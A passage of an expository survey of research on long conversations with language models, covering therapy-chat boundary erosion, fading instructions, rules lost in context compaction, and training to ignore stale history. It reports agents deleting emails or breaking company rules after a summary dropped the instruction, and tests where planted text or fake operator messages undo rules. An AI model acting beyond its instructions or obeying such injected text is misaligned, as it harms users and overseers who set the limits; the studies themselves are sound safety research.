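Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, looked for a different failure, in which a model promises too much when trying to comfort someone. GPT-5.2 played 50 patients, who talked to DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 for up to 20 turns. A conversation ended when the model crossed a boundary, for example by guaranteeing that the patient would be fine or acting as their therapist. About half the failures were such guarantees.

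When patients followed a script that slowly increased the pressure, models crossed a boundary in 87.3% of conversations, after 9.21 turns on average. When patients adapted to each reply and pressed on any sign of weakness, the rate was almost the same, at 88%, but models crossed a boundary sooner, after 4.64 turns on average.

These rates sound like evidence that boundaries wear down, but a long conversation also gives a model more chances to fail. If the chance of crossing a boundary is $p$ at every turn, the chance of doing so within 20 turns is

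$$1-(1-p)^{20}$$

If the chance of failure stays at $p = 0.1$ per turn, 88% of 20-turn conversations will contain at least one failure, and the first will come after 7.2 turns on average. With the script, first failures came later, so the risk probably grew during the conversation, but the pressure in the script grew too. With adaptive patients, they came earlier. What the patient asks for therefore seems to matter more than how many turns have passed, which fits the earlier finding that the latest message largely determines persona drift in therapy-like conversations.

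### When old messages are the warning

If long histories weaken safeguards, judging every request by itself would remove the pressure of earlier turns, but also information needed to recognise some dangerous requests. For example, a question about the maximum dose of a sleeping pill is ordinary from someone with a new prescription, but it may indicate a risk of suicide if the person wrote an hour earlier that they couldn't see a reason to go on. The relevant part of the history, $R(h)$, may also consist of several remarks that each seem harmless.

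Signs of risk can also be spread across separate chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about earlier messages that suggest a risk of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, and ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from ChatGPT's general memory, which can have unwanted effects on unrelated requests, as a later section describes. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use such context, for example by calming the situation or withholding dangerous details.

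| OpenAI's internal tests | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in safe responses, one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Improvement in safe responses, several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the change, so the table can't show how often ChatGPT still fails. If the 50% is a relative improvement, ChatGPT had previously responded safely in at most two-thirds of those tests, since the new rate can't exceed 100%. The tests imitated especially difficult cases, so we can't infer much from them about ordinary use.

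Reported safety figures depend heavily on the test. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that an update had cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80%. According to The Decoder, OpenAI considered the updated model more than 95% reliable in longer, challenging conversations. Seven months later, the company still had harder long conversations where there was plenty of room for improvement.

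In more than 4,000 evaluations, the safety summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an error in a summary could lead ChatGPT to treat an innocent request in a later chat as suspicious. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries. But everyday chats are an easy test, because few of them involve the subjects the summaries cover. A better test would be chats in which a crime novelist asks about poisons over several weeks.

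## Why do some instructions fade while others outlast their purpose?

Suppose the user in the debugging session also wrote, early on, "Don't change the live site until I tell you to." The model might later write her toast in one line, following a stale instruction that she gave for debugging and has finished with. When she returns to the website, it might also change the live site without asking, because an instruction that still applies has faded.

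As with the revoked rules in *StateWise*, a remedy for one failure can make the other worse. Repeating all her instructions before every reply would protect the live site but make a one-line toast more likely, and telling the model to give old instructions less weight would do the reverse. The two instructions are about equally old, so the model can't tell from their age which one to follow. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a requirement like these a "side constraint" and say it holds until the user revises or revokes it, or until its scope ends, but users often leave the scope unstated.

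### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

Two studies from 2026 seem to contradict each other on which rules models stop following. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) ran 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. In the second turn, the model read a company policy that set three requirements for the form of its replies, such as including an incident number, and five prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. At a turn between 5 and 25, depending on the session, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. Gamage concludes that models become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation gets longer but continue to follow requirements.

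Gamage gives results over time for each rule in four models. Gemma 4 31B followed nearly every rule at every depth in the conversation. For the other three, the table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule at turn 5, then at turn 25.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 37 → 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 57 → 100 |
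| End with an audit tag | 100 → 100 | 47 → 33 | 43 → 87 |
| No bullet points | 73 → 20 | 60 → 10 | 77 → 63 |
| No code blocks | 100 → 53 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 100 |
| No headings | 100 → 87 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| No first person | 100 → 97 | 100 → 93 | 100 → 97 |
| No "however" | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 97 |

The conclusion depends mainly on one prohibition, the ban on bullet points. Mistral also began to use code blocks despite the ban on them, but the models mostly followed the other prohibitions. The ban on the first person barely faded, although Gamage classes it as equally hard as the ban on bullet points. Some requirements also failed to persist. Qwen left out the closing audit tag more than half the time, even at turn 5.

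Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, found almost the reverse. The experiment borrows from research on prospective memory (remembering to do something later) and used single messages instead of conversations. Mittal took 90 prompts that combine a task with a checkable rule, such as writing an essay in capital letters, and varied the workload by adding a second task, such as a trivia question, some arithmetic or an article to summarise. Without the extra task, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B followed the rules 86 to 89% of the time. With five arithmetic problems added, they followed them 67 to 72% of the time.

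Compliance fell most for instructions that applied to the end of the reply. When Mittal added one arithmetic problem, compliance with a required closing phrase fell by 50 percentage points in DeepSeek and 17 in the other two models. Compliance with a ban on commas fell by 11 points in DeepSeek and did not fall in the others, and compliance with bans on particular words did not fall at all. Mittal used only six prompts for each kind of rule, so these figures are rough.

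### Depth, load or the kind of rule?

Many of the failures Mittal reports may not be forgetting. In one prompt, the model had to write a rap song about Alexander the Great that finished with "Peace!" and no words after it, then summarise a news article. o4-mini ended the song with "Peace!" and then wrote the summary. The checker marked this as a failure because the whole reply didn't end with "Peace!", but the instruction was about how to finish the song.

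Mittal read 187 replies that got the added task right but broke the rule. Of these, 169 belong to categories that could be explained by the model applying a rule only to the task it came with, such as keeping a format for the first task and changing it for the second. Not all of the replies fit this explanation. Llama, told to answer a single trivia question in capitals only, still wrote "Binnacle" mostly in lower case. A model that limits rules in this way will do badly on this test, but the same habit would keep the user from getting a one-line toast.

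Unclear scope also affects the evidence for reminders. When Mittal put the rule under a heading and ended the prompts with a reminder to follow it, compliance rose to between 90 and 100%. However, these prompts also left out the original task, leaving only one task the rule could apply to. In another experiment, with one to five rules per prompt, Mittal varied only the reminder. Adding it raised the share of replies that followed every rule by an average of 2 to 6 percentage points, depending on the model, but lowered that share in some conditions.

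The kind of rule matters too, because a model would obey some rules without having read them. Let $w$ be the probability that a rule influences the reply, and $d$ the probability that the model would comply anyway. Then

$$\text{compliance} = w + (1-w)d$$

Suppose $w$ has fallen to 0.2 by turn 25. If the model would avoid "however" in 95% of reports anyway, it still follows a rule against the word 96% of the time. If it would otherwise always use bullet points in a long report, it follows a rule against them only 20% of the time. Both rules have faded equally, but the first still appears to hold. Every session in Gamage's experiment included the policy, so we don't know $d$ for any of the rules.

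Mittal's ban on commas is a useful test because long replies rarely avoid commas by chance. The models mostly obeyed it, so prohibitions don't seem to be weak in themselves, at least when the rule and the task are in the same message. A ban on something the model does by habit probably weakens later in a conversation, which single-message tests couldn't have shown. Some of Mittal's failures are probably due to the added work, and many of the rest to unclear scope. Settling the question would require testing the same rules at several conversation depths and workloads, and measuring what the models do with no rule.

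### Fading attention or copied replies?

Gamage's main explanation is that the policy gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows, until it can no longer override a habit. Adding descriptions of 20 extra software tools to some sessions, about 10,000 tokens in all, lowered compliance with the ban on bullet points at every depth in Qwen and Nemotron. In Mistral, it lowered compliance from 73% to 50% at turn 5 but made no consistent difference later, which is odd if the volume of text weakens the policy.

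A control test on two other models also suggests that length isn't the whole cause. Meaningless tool descriptions of similar length accounted for 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B. Gamage used services that don't show the models' attention, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

Alternatively, models may copy their own earlier replies, as in many-shot steering. Each reply with the incident number is an example of including it. A reply without bullet points is a less obvious example of avoiding them, and a single reply with bullet points is an example of breaking the rule. Gamage objects that if copying explained everything, models would meet the requirements reliably from the start, and some didn't. But examples take time to build up. Nemotron included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and in all of them at turn 25. This rise is consistent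 with copying, whereas fading attention would lead to a decline. All eight rules were in the same document, so differences in distance can't explain why some faded and others didn't.

Copying therefore explains the requirements better. For bullet points, either or both explanations could be right. To distinguish them, Gamage proposes replacing the model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule. If bullet points then stayed rare at turn 25, the model's own earlier lapses would explain why they otherwise become more common.

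Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, measured influence instead of attention in small open models. They deleted everything from one source, such as the system prompt or the user, and calculated how much the probabilities for the first word of the reply changed. In conversations of several turns, the system prompt had no more influence on average than the user's messages, even when the model followed the system prompt. They attribute this to earlier exchanges in a format the user had asked for, which fits the copying explanation. However, deleting the user's messages also deletes the request the model is answering, which would change almost any reply.

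Their remedy adjusts the word probabilities whenever a less authoritative source has more influence than a more authoritative one. In multi-turn conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with that prompt from 31% to 51%. It would presumably strengthen an outdated system instruction just as much.

### Telling a change of subject from a refinement

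To drop a stale instruction that nobody has withdrawn, a model has to detect that the user has moved on. *Beyond Continuity* (Sinha, Steck and colleagues, 2026) tested this by joining the openings of unrelated conversations. The model had to label each user message as a change of subject or a refinement of the current one, and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. The correct list was empty when the subject changed. The "over-carry rate" is the share of these changes at which the model listed any earlier turns.

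The table shows this rate for six of the ten models, first without and then with a cue phrase that signalled the change.

| Model | Factual questions | Casual chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% → 88% | 95% → 93% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% → 84% | 96% → 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% → 43% | 100% → 97% |
| o3 | 0% → 0% | 31% → 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1% → 0% | 11% → 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0% → 0% | 4% → 2% |

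Cues helped models recognise a change of subject more than they helped them act on it. In the casual chats, cues raised Llama's score for detecting changes from 0.55 to 0.77, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms, but the model still listed old turns as relevant 93% of the time. Wang and Sun found a similar gap with overwritten facts. Most models were also worse at detecting changes that came later in the conversation.

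A low over-carry rate doesn't by itself show good judgement. Phi-4, another small model, had a rate near zero on the factual questions but detected changes poorly. The ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, only labelled the turns, so the test doesn't measure how often old context would have spoiled an answer.

Under this test, as in Gupta and colleagues' work, nothing should carry over when the subject changes, so using Marta's name in the toast would count as a mistake. The test also doesn't cover cases where someone returns to an earlier subject and needs an old rule again.

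### When a summary deletes the rule

In all the cases so far, the model failed to follow a rule that was still in its context. Compaction can remove a rule altogether if the summary leaves it out. But compaction doesn't reliably clear unwanted influence, since summaries often leave persona drift in place.

Wang and colleagues asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction replaced the earlier conversation with a summary. After compaction, the agent deleted emails in 30 sessions when the user sent a message such as "continue". In 28 of these, the summary had left out the instruction. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one session that the researchers describe, the summary had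 also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so a repeated instruction would conflict with the task in the summary.

The message to continue came only after compaction, so it may have caused some of the deletions. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) offers a better comparison because the final request was the same with and without compaction. An agent received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, did some unrelated work, and then got a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke a rule when they could see the full history. After one compaction, they broke one 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5.

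The missing rule caused these violations. Agents never broke the rule when the summary kept it, but they broke it 38% of the time when the summary left it out. Both figures include sessions in which planted text encouraged the summariser to drop the rule. Chen also edited summaries for GLM-5.1 by hand. The model broke the rule 60% of the time when it was missing and never after Chen put it back. It also never broke the rule in a long history that Chen left uncompressed.

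GLM-5.1 did well in the main test largely because it wrote good summaries. It broke rules 7% of the time when it worked from its own summaries and 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. But with the same kind of DeepSeek summary, Claude broke the rules 33% of the time and DeepSeek 93%, so Chen goes too far in concluding that violations depend on the summariser and not on the agent.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for a company's own rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not revealing someone's social security number. In the formula above, deleting a rule sets $w$ to zero, so compliance falls to $d$. Training a model makes $d$ high for safety norms, but not for a spending limit that wasn't in its training data. A test that covered only general safety norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

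### How many rules get lost, and which?

Estimates of the loss vary with how hard the test is. Wang and colleagues found that summaries kept 17% of rules on average, but they put each rule at the start of about 100,000 tokens of other material. Their average also includes two methods that kept no rules and don't use a language model to write a summary. GPT-5.4 mini kept between 7% and 98% of rules, depending on the kind of conversation.

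In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 shorten files of standing instructions for coding agents, taken from 20 software projects. The model shortened each file with the compaction command of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It kept 53% of the safety rules after one round and 10% after five, although the prompt included an instruction to keep every rule word for word.

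Each round had to halve the text, and the researchers cut off anything over the limit. The first result is more damning because rules made up only 12% of the items in a larger sample, so half a file is usually enough room for them. After five rounds, only $0.5^5$, or about 3%, of the original length is left, so no summariser could have kept most of the rules word for word. If every round had kept 53% of the remaining rules, $0.53^5$, or about 4%, would have survived. More did, so the later rounds lost a smaller share of the remaining rules than the first, and the word "cliff" doesn't quite fit.

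Compaction drops fewer instructions overall in real coding sessions, but it drops some kinds far more often than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) examined 269 instructions that users had given in 44 sessions before a compaction. The next summary left out 19% of them, or about 25% according to a second judge model.

| Kind of instruction | Left out of the summary |
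|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

Summaries omitted rules about how to work and what to leave alone, such as "Don't change the live site", about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues think this happens because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without instructions about what not to do.

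### Why benchmarks hide the loss

Salle and colleagues also ran agents on long benchmark tasks and forced compaction at different points. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse when compaction came early. Its score for reproducing research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38.

Compaction looks harmless on these tasks because the goal never changes and the agent's work stays in files. An agent that loses track can reread its own code, but it can't recover a rule that existed only in the conversation. In one of the benchmarks, agents rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access and no wrapping of the original. On average, the first summary in a run left out 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the software's prompt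 included a request for lasting constraints. The score doesn't reflect these omissions unless someone checks for cheating.

Some of that increase may come from the mix of models. GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51. If the models that compact most often also drop the most rules, they will dominate the later averages. The lost rules also didn't start the cheating in these runs, because it began before the first compaction. The evidence that losing a rule changes an agent's behaviour comes from Chen's experiment and the deleted emails.

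### Keeping rules out of the summary

Compacting earlier, while the history is short, may preserve more rules in each round, but it also means more rounds. Wang and colleagues found that some summarisers kept about 90% of rules from 10,000 tokens of tool use, and far fewer from 100,000. In Chen's tests, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Keeping the oldest turn intact prevented violations in those tests, where the rule came first, but it wouldn't protect a rule that the user added halfway through.

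All three groups that propose a fix suggest storing rules separately and adding them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues use a second process to extract the rules, and more than 90% of them survived. Chen's version, Constraint Pinning, brought violations back to 0% and added about 47 tokens. Agents with a pinned rule also completed 99% of permitted actions, so they weren't avoiding violations by refusing everything.

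Zerhoudi and colleagues sort every line of an agent's instructions by type. Their method keeps rules and procedures word for word, condenses facts and preferences, and drops records of past events. It kept 96% of safety rules over five rounds of compression, but only 80% when it cut the text to a tenth of its original length in a single step. This suggests that by the fifth round it was probably allowed more text than the summariser that kept 10% of the rules.

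Any such method has to recognise a rule first, and many rules aren't phrased as rules. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" is a plain statement, but it rules out a class of drugs. A classifier based on wording caught 62% of rules phrased this way, compared with 90% for one based on whether removing the line could make some action unsafe.

Pinning also brings back the problem of stale instructions, because a pinned rule stays until something removes it. Chen tested whether a false notice could cancel one. A notice inside a tool's output almost never worked, but a recent message that imitated the operator raised violations from 0% to 17%. Labelling the rule as impossible to override lowered the rate to 10%, but a model that obeyed the label perfectly would also ignore a genuine change. Chen therefore suggests that operators cancel rules through a separate channel, outside the text the model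 reads. That would work for a company's email policy but not for "Answer in one line", because the software would have to stop pinning that rule for the toast and pin it again afterwards without the user asking.

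## Can a model be trained to set aside history that no longer matters?

A model reads the whole conversation, so it has more information than software that pins rules, and several groups have tried to train models to ignore history that no longer matters. Most of them work on a narrower problem, the split tasks introduced by Laban and colleagues, in which the facts arrive over several turns. The same model can usually solve these tasks when it gets all the facts at once, so its behaviour in that case can serve as the training target for its behaviour in the split version.

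### Learning from a cleaned copy of the conversation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the word probabilities of another, the teacher. Here the two are usually copies of the same model that read different versions of a conversation. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. The user reveals the task piece by piece and the student answers each message, which produces a messy history $h$.
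2. After the last message, the student writes its final reply $y$ with $h$ in view.
3. The teacher reads a cleaned version $c$ of the conversation. It doesn't write a reply. Instead, at each position in $y$, it takes the student's words so far and calculates how probable each possible next token is.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, measure the gap as

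$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid h, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid c, y_{<t})\big)$$

where $p_\theta$ is the student, $p_0$ is the teacher, $y_{<t}$ is the reply up to position $t$, and $T$ is its length in tokens. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A loss of zero would mean that the student had context isolation, with $c$ in the role of $R(h)$, the relevant part of the history. Whoever builds $c$ therefore decides what counts as relevant.

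*MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-7B. A user asks for the difference between Alice's age and Erica's, then says that Erica is 30 and that Beth is 5 years older than Erica. The model guesses too early and answers 5. The user adds that Alice is 7 years older than Beth, and the model answers 7, but the right answer is 12.

Suppose the final reply is a single number, with these invented probabilities:

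| Answer | Student before training | Teacher with clean history | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

Before training, the loss is

$$0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.90} + 0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.08} + 0.10\ln\frac{0.10}{0.02} = -0.33 + 1.21 + 0.16 = 1.04$$

and after training it is about 0.02. Most of the initial loss comes from the 7, which the student favours and the teacher considers unlikely. If the two distributions swap places in the formula, the loss mainly punishes the student for neglecting answers that the teacher favours. Lin and colleagues tried this too, and it worked slightly less well.

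A small divergence also limits how far the student's accuracy can be from the teacher's. If the divergence over a whole reply is at most $\varepsilon$, their chances of being right differ by at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which is 10 percentage points when $\varepsilon = 0.02$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the sum over all tokens in the reply, not the average that training minimises. A student that closely matches a poor teacher will therefore be wrong about as often as the teacher.

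### What goes into the clean version?

Three versions of this recipe differ in what the teacher reads and in how they treat the replies before the last one.

| Method | What the teacher reads for the final reply | Training of earlier replies |
|---|---|---|
| MAIGO | All the user's messages, then the whole task restated | Yes, with a teacher that reads only the user's messages so far |
| Canonical-context distillation (Lin and colleagues) | The original task in one message | None |
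| *Found in Conversation* | All the pieces as a list in one message | Yes, on examples that wait or ask for missing facts |

All three methods greatly improved accuracy on split tasks. The figures below come from different models and simulated users, so they don't show which method is best.

| Method and model | Tasks | Split task | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIGO, Qwen2.5-7B | Maths, tools, databases, code | 52.8% → 66.1% | 79.3% → 78.6% |
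| Canonical-context, Qwen3-8B | Maths | 65.9% → 82.5% | 90.2% → 90.2% |
| *Found in Conversation*, Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 44.7% → 71.7% | 71.5% → 72.3% |
| *Found in Conversation*, Phi-4 (14B) | Maths | 61.2% → 82.4% | 89.4% → 88.0% |

MAIGO trains the earlier replies because they become part of the history for later ones. A teacher that read the whole task during those earlier turns would know facts the user hadn't given yet, and could teach the student to guess. Accuracy on split tasks was 4.5 points lower without training on the earlier replies. MAIGO helped most with calls to software tools, where accuracy rose from 17.8% to 46.8%, and least with code, where it rose from 80.6% to 85.2%.

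Training a model to set aside its old replies can also make it better at using what the user said. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a user asks how many flights there are, then limits the question to United Airlines, and then to flights arriving in Aberdeen. The original model's last database query covered all airlines flying to Aberdeen, but after training the model kept both conditions.

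Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only on maths, but its average score on five other kinds of split task rose from 36.9 to 49.8. Not all of this improvement seems to depend on distillation. Ordinary fine-tuning on worked answers, with the same messy histories, raised accuracy on tool calls from 58.0% to 84.7%, about as much as distillation did, but didn't improve maths. Practice at finishing a task after a messy conversation may be enough to improve tool calls, while improving maths seems to require the comparison with a clean history.

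In *Found in Conversation*, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were trained on maths problems split across several messages, and afterwards reached 92 to 100% of their original single-message accuracy. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 100%, but this is less impressive because training lowered its accuracy on the same facts in one message from 60.2% to 52.6%. Extending the skill to databases and tools took 45 to 201 additional training examples per model and task.

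The method also departs from step 3 of the recipe by having both copies score a reply that the teacher wrote, although the student still writes the earlier replies. When the researchers replaced those earlier replies with stock phrases during training, Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.0% instead of 71.7%.

A more capable teacher doesn't necessarily help. When Llama-3.1-8B taught the 3B model by standard distillation, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 30.7%. Lin and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B learned split maths problems better from a copy of itself than from the 14B version (82.5% against 69.9%). A larger model may have a different style of wording and reasoning, which the student then has to learn as well as how to handle the history.

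Some of these gains come from creating less bad history rather than setting it aside. After the training in *Found in Conversation*, models asked for missing facts instead of guessing, and most used 17 to 33% fewer tokens per conversation. To test separately whether the trained model could set bad history aside, Lin and colleagues gave it and the original model the same complete maths problem, followed by an assistant message with a wrong answer. The original model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%, while the trained model still scored 89.3%.

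### Is training better than deleting the replies?

On these tasks, removing the old replies works almost as well as training. In Lin and colleagues' tests, neutralisation alone raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on split maths from 65.9% to 80.6%. Training took it to 82.5%. When Zheng and colleagues deleted the untrained Qwen2.5-7B's replies and had it answer again, accuracy rose from 60% to 78% in maths, from 17% to 54% in tool calls, and by about 5 points in databases and code.

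The main reason to prefer training would be that a trained model can still use an old reply when it matters. Split tasks can't test this, because the user's messages contain everything the model needs, so it can ignore its own replies without doing worse.

This training could make answers much worse for requests such as "The second one is not working", which depend on an earlier reply. A teacher given only the user's messages would have to guess what "the second one" was, and training on such a conversation would push the student towards the same guess. Split tasks contain no requests like this, but a model trained on them to ignore old replies might also ignore replies it needs, just as the effects of training in maths spread to other tasks.

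Lin and colleagues ran a small test of this kind of retention. During a split maths problem, the user asked the model to make up a number and remember it. At the end, the user asked for the sum of that number, which appeared only in the model's reply, and the problem's answer. The trained model got 82.5% right, the same as its score without the extra number. So it can still use its earlier replies, at least when the user has told it to remember something. Lin and colleagues don't report the untrained model's score, so the test can't show whether training weakened this ability. A harder test would mix decisions the user had accepted with guesses the user had rejected, without saying in advance which would matter.

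The clean versions have the opposite problem because they keep all of the user's messages. MAIGO's teacher would still receive "Answer in one line" and might write a one-line toast itself. This training could stop a model from copying forty short answers, but it would not teach it that the instruction no longer applies.

### Rewarding agreement with the single-message answer

Reinforcement learning offers another way to use the model's behaviour with a clean history. The model writes several replies to the same conversation, each reply gets a reward, and training makes the better ones more likely. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, use the reward

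$$R = R_{\text{right}} + \frac{1}{G}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_0(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})\right)^{1/T}$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $G$ is the number of replies in the comparison. The second part, called the single-turn anchor, measures how likely the original model would have been to write this reply if it had received all the facts in one message. For example, if the original model gives a reply's four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, their geometric mean is 0.87. If the last probability were 0.1, the mean would be 0.50. With eight replies, the anchor adds at most 0.125, so a right answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

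Chen and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which it did worse than when it was given everything in one message. They tested conversations in which the user adds facts, as in the split tasks, and conversations in which the user starts with a complete problem that contains wrong values and then corrects them. The table gives accuracy in maths before training, after training with a reward for right answers only, and after training with both that reward and the anchor.

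| Model | User adds facts | User corrects facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.3% → 63.6% → 71.5% | 60.3% → 73.4% → 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% → 80.3% → 85.7% | 66.9% → 83.6% → 82.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.2% → 83.9% → 90.3% | 81.4% → 88.2% → 89.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 47.0% → 60.8% → 64.9% | 58.5% → 62.0% → 64.0% |

Most of the improvement usually came from rewarding right answers. The anchor added another 4 to 8 points when the user supplied new facts, but made little difference when the user corrected old ones. It may be most useful for tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, because a version that used only the anchor did about as well as the full method.

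The corrections are closer to the problem of stale information, because the user's own earlier message is wrong. *Found in Conversation* includes a smaller test of the same kind. After the paper's training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 71.0% of problems when the simulated user made no mistakes, and 69.5% of the same problems when the user stated false values and later corrected them. That test covered only 20 problems, and in both studies the user says outright that a value has changed, which someone who moves on to a wedding toast does not do.

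When Zheng and colleagues ran the anchor method themselves, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on split tasks from 52.8% to 57.6%, compared with 66.1% for MAIGO. Distillation has the advantage of correcting the probabilities at every token, while reinforcement learning has to learn from one number per reply. But the comparison allowed only 100 training steps, which may be too few for reinforcement learning.

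Chen and colleagues also checked whether the trained models still used earlier turns. They had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning in the reply before it. Before training, the resemblance was equally strong whether the history led to a right or a wrong answer. After training, it stayed strong for the good histories and weakened for the bad ones. This fits selective use of history, but two correct solutions to the same problem will resemble each other even if the model ignores the first. In another test, models summarised tens of thousands of tokens of documents that arrived over several turns. Three of the four models improved and the fourth barely changed. But the documents came from the user, so a model could do well without using its own earlier replies.

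### Preferring the action chosen with less history

Agents need a different approach, since an agent in a maze has no single message that contains the whole task. To reduce conversational inertia, Wan and colleagues have the same model choose an action twice in the same situation, once after reading its full history and once after reading only the last six rounds. If the actions differ, their method, Context Preference Learning, treats the one based on the shorter history as better.

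The agent then carries out the action from the full history. This is deliberate, because it fills the record with the kind of repetitive behaviour that the model has to learn to escape. Training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a^{\text{short}} \mid c)}{p_0(a^{\text{short}} \mid c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(a^{\text{long}} \mid c)}{p_0(a^{\text{long}} \mid c)}\right]\right)$$

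where $a^{\text{short}}$ and $a^{\text{long}}$ are the two actions, $c$ is the short history, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preference counts. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, $p_\theta$ and $p_0$ are the same, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. It falls as the model becomes more inclined towards the short-history action, relative to where it started. The method needs neither rewards from the environment nor examples from an expert.

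The table shows average scores in eight environments before and after training.

| History available to the agent | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 54.4 → 59.0 | 48.3 → 47.9 |
| Last six rounds | 64.9 → 67.4 | 58.6 → 58.7 |
| Up to twelve rounds, then cut back to one | 68.9 → 72.5 | 59.2 → 59.8 |

Qwen improved with every kind of history after training, but Llama hardly changed. Even for Qwen, cutting the history on its own worked much better than training alone. Wan and colleagues also found that training barely changed Qwen's scores on two general knowledge and reasoning exams.

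The preference for less history is a rule of thumb that will sometimes be wrong. Suppose an agent found a locked door thirty steps ago. With the full history, it would know to go elsewhere, but with only the last six rounds it might return to the door. Context Preference Learning would still favour going back. Comparing six rounds with the full history worked better than comparing one round with six (72.5 against 70.3), which suggests that some recent history is worth keeping.

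None of the eight environments separately measures whether an agent still uses an important early discovery. In the household tasks, both models scored 1.5 points lower after training when they had their full history. These small declines may be due to chance, but a dedicated test would be worth running.

### Misleading records of tool use

An agent's history also contains the results of its tools, so keeping only the user's messages would remove facts the agent needs. Wu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *When History Lies*, use a more selective clean version. Their benchmark, ContextPollute-Bench, consists of customer service conversations for airlines and shops. In one example, an assistant has everything it needs to update a booking, but its history also shows a failed attempt that used the label "paymentId" where the tool's current instructions require "payment_id". The failed attempt didn't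 change the booking, so it shouldn't affect the next step.

Each item comes in three versions: the original history, the same history with a misleading record inserted, and a summary of the reliable facts, which can include the user's aims, company policy and genuine tool results. The right next step is the same in all three. The misleading record is one of eleven kinds, such as a false claim that a task is complete or another customer's details.

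The score is the average of how often the model makes exactly the right tool call when it needs one and how often it makes no call when it doesn't need one.

| Model | Misleading history | Original history | Reliable summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 47.2% | 67.1% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.9% | 84.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 71.7% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.9% | 58.3% | 66.1% |
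| Qwen3-1.7B after training | 87.0% | 84.5% | – |
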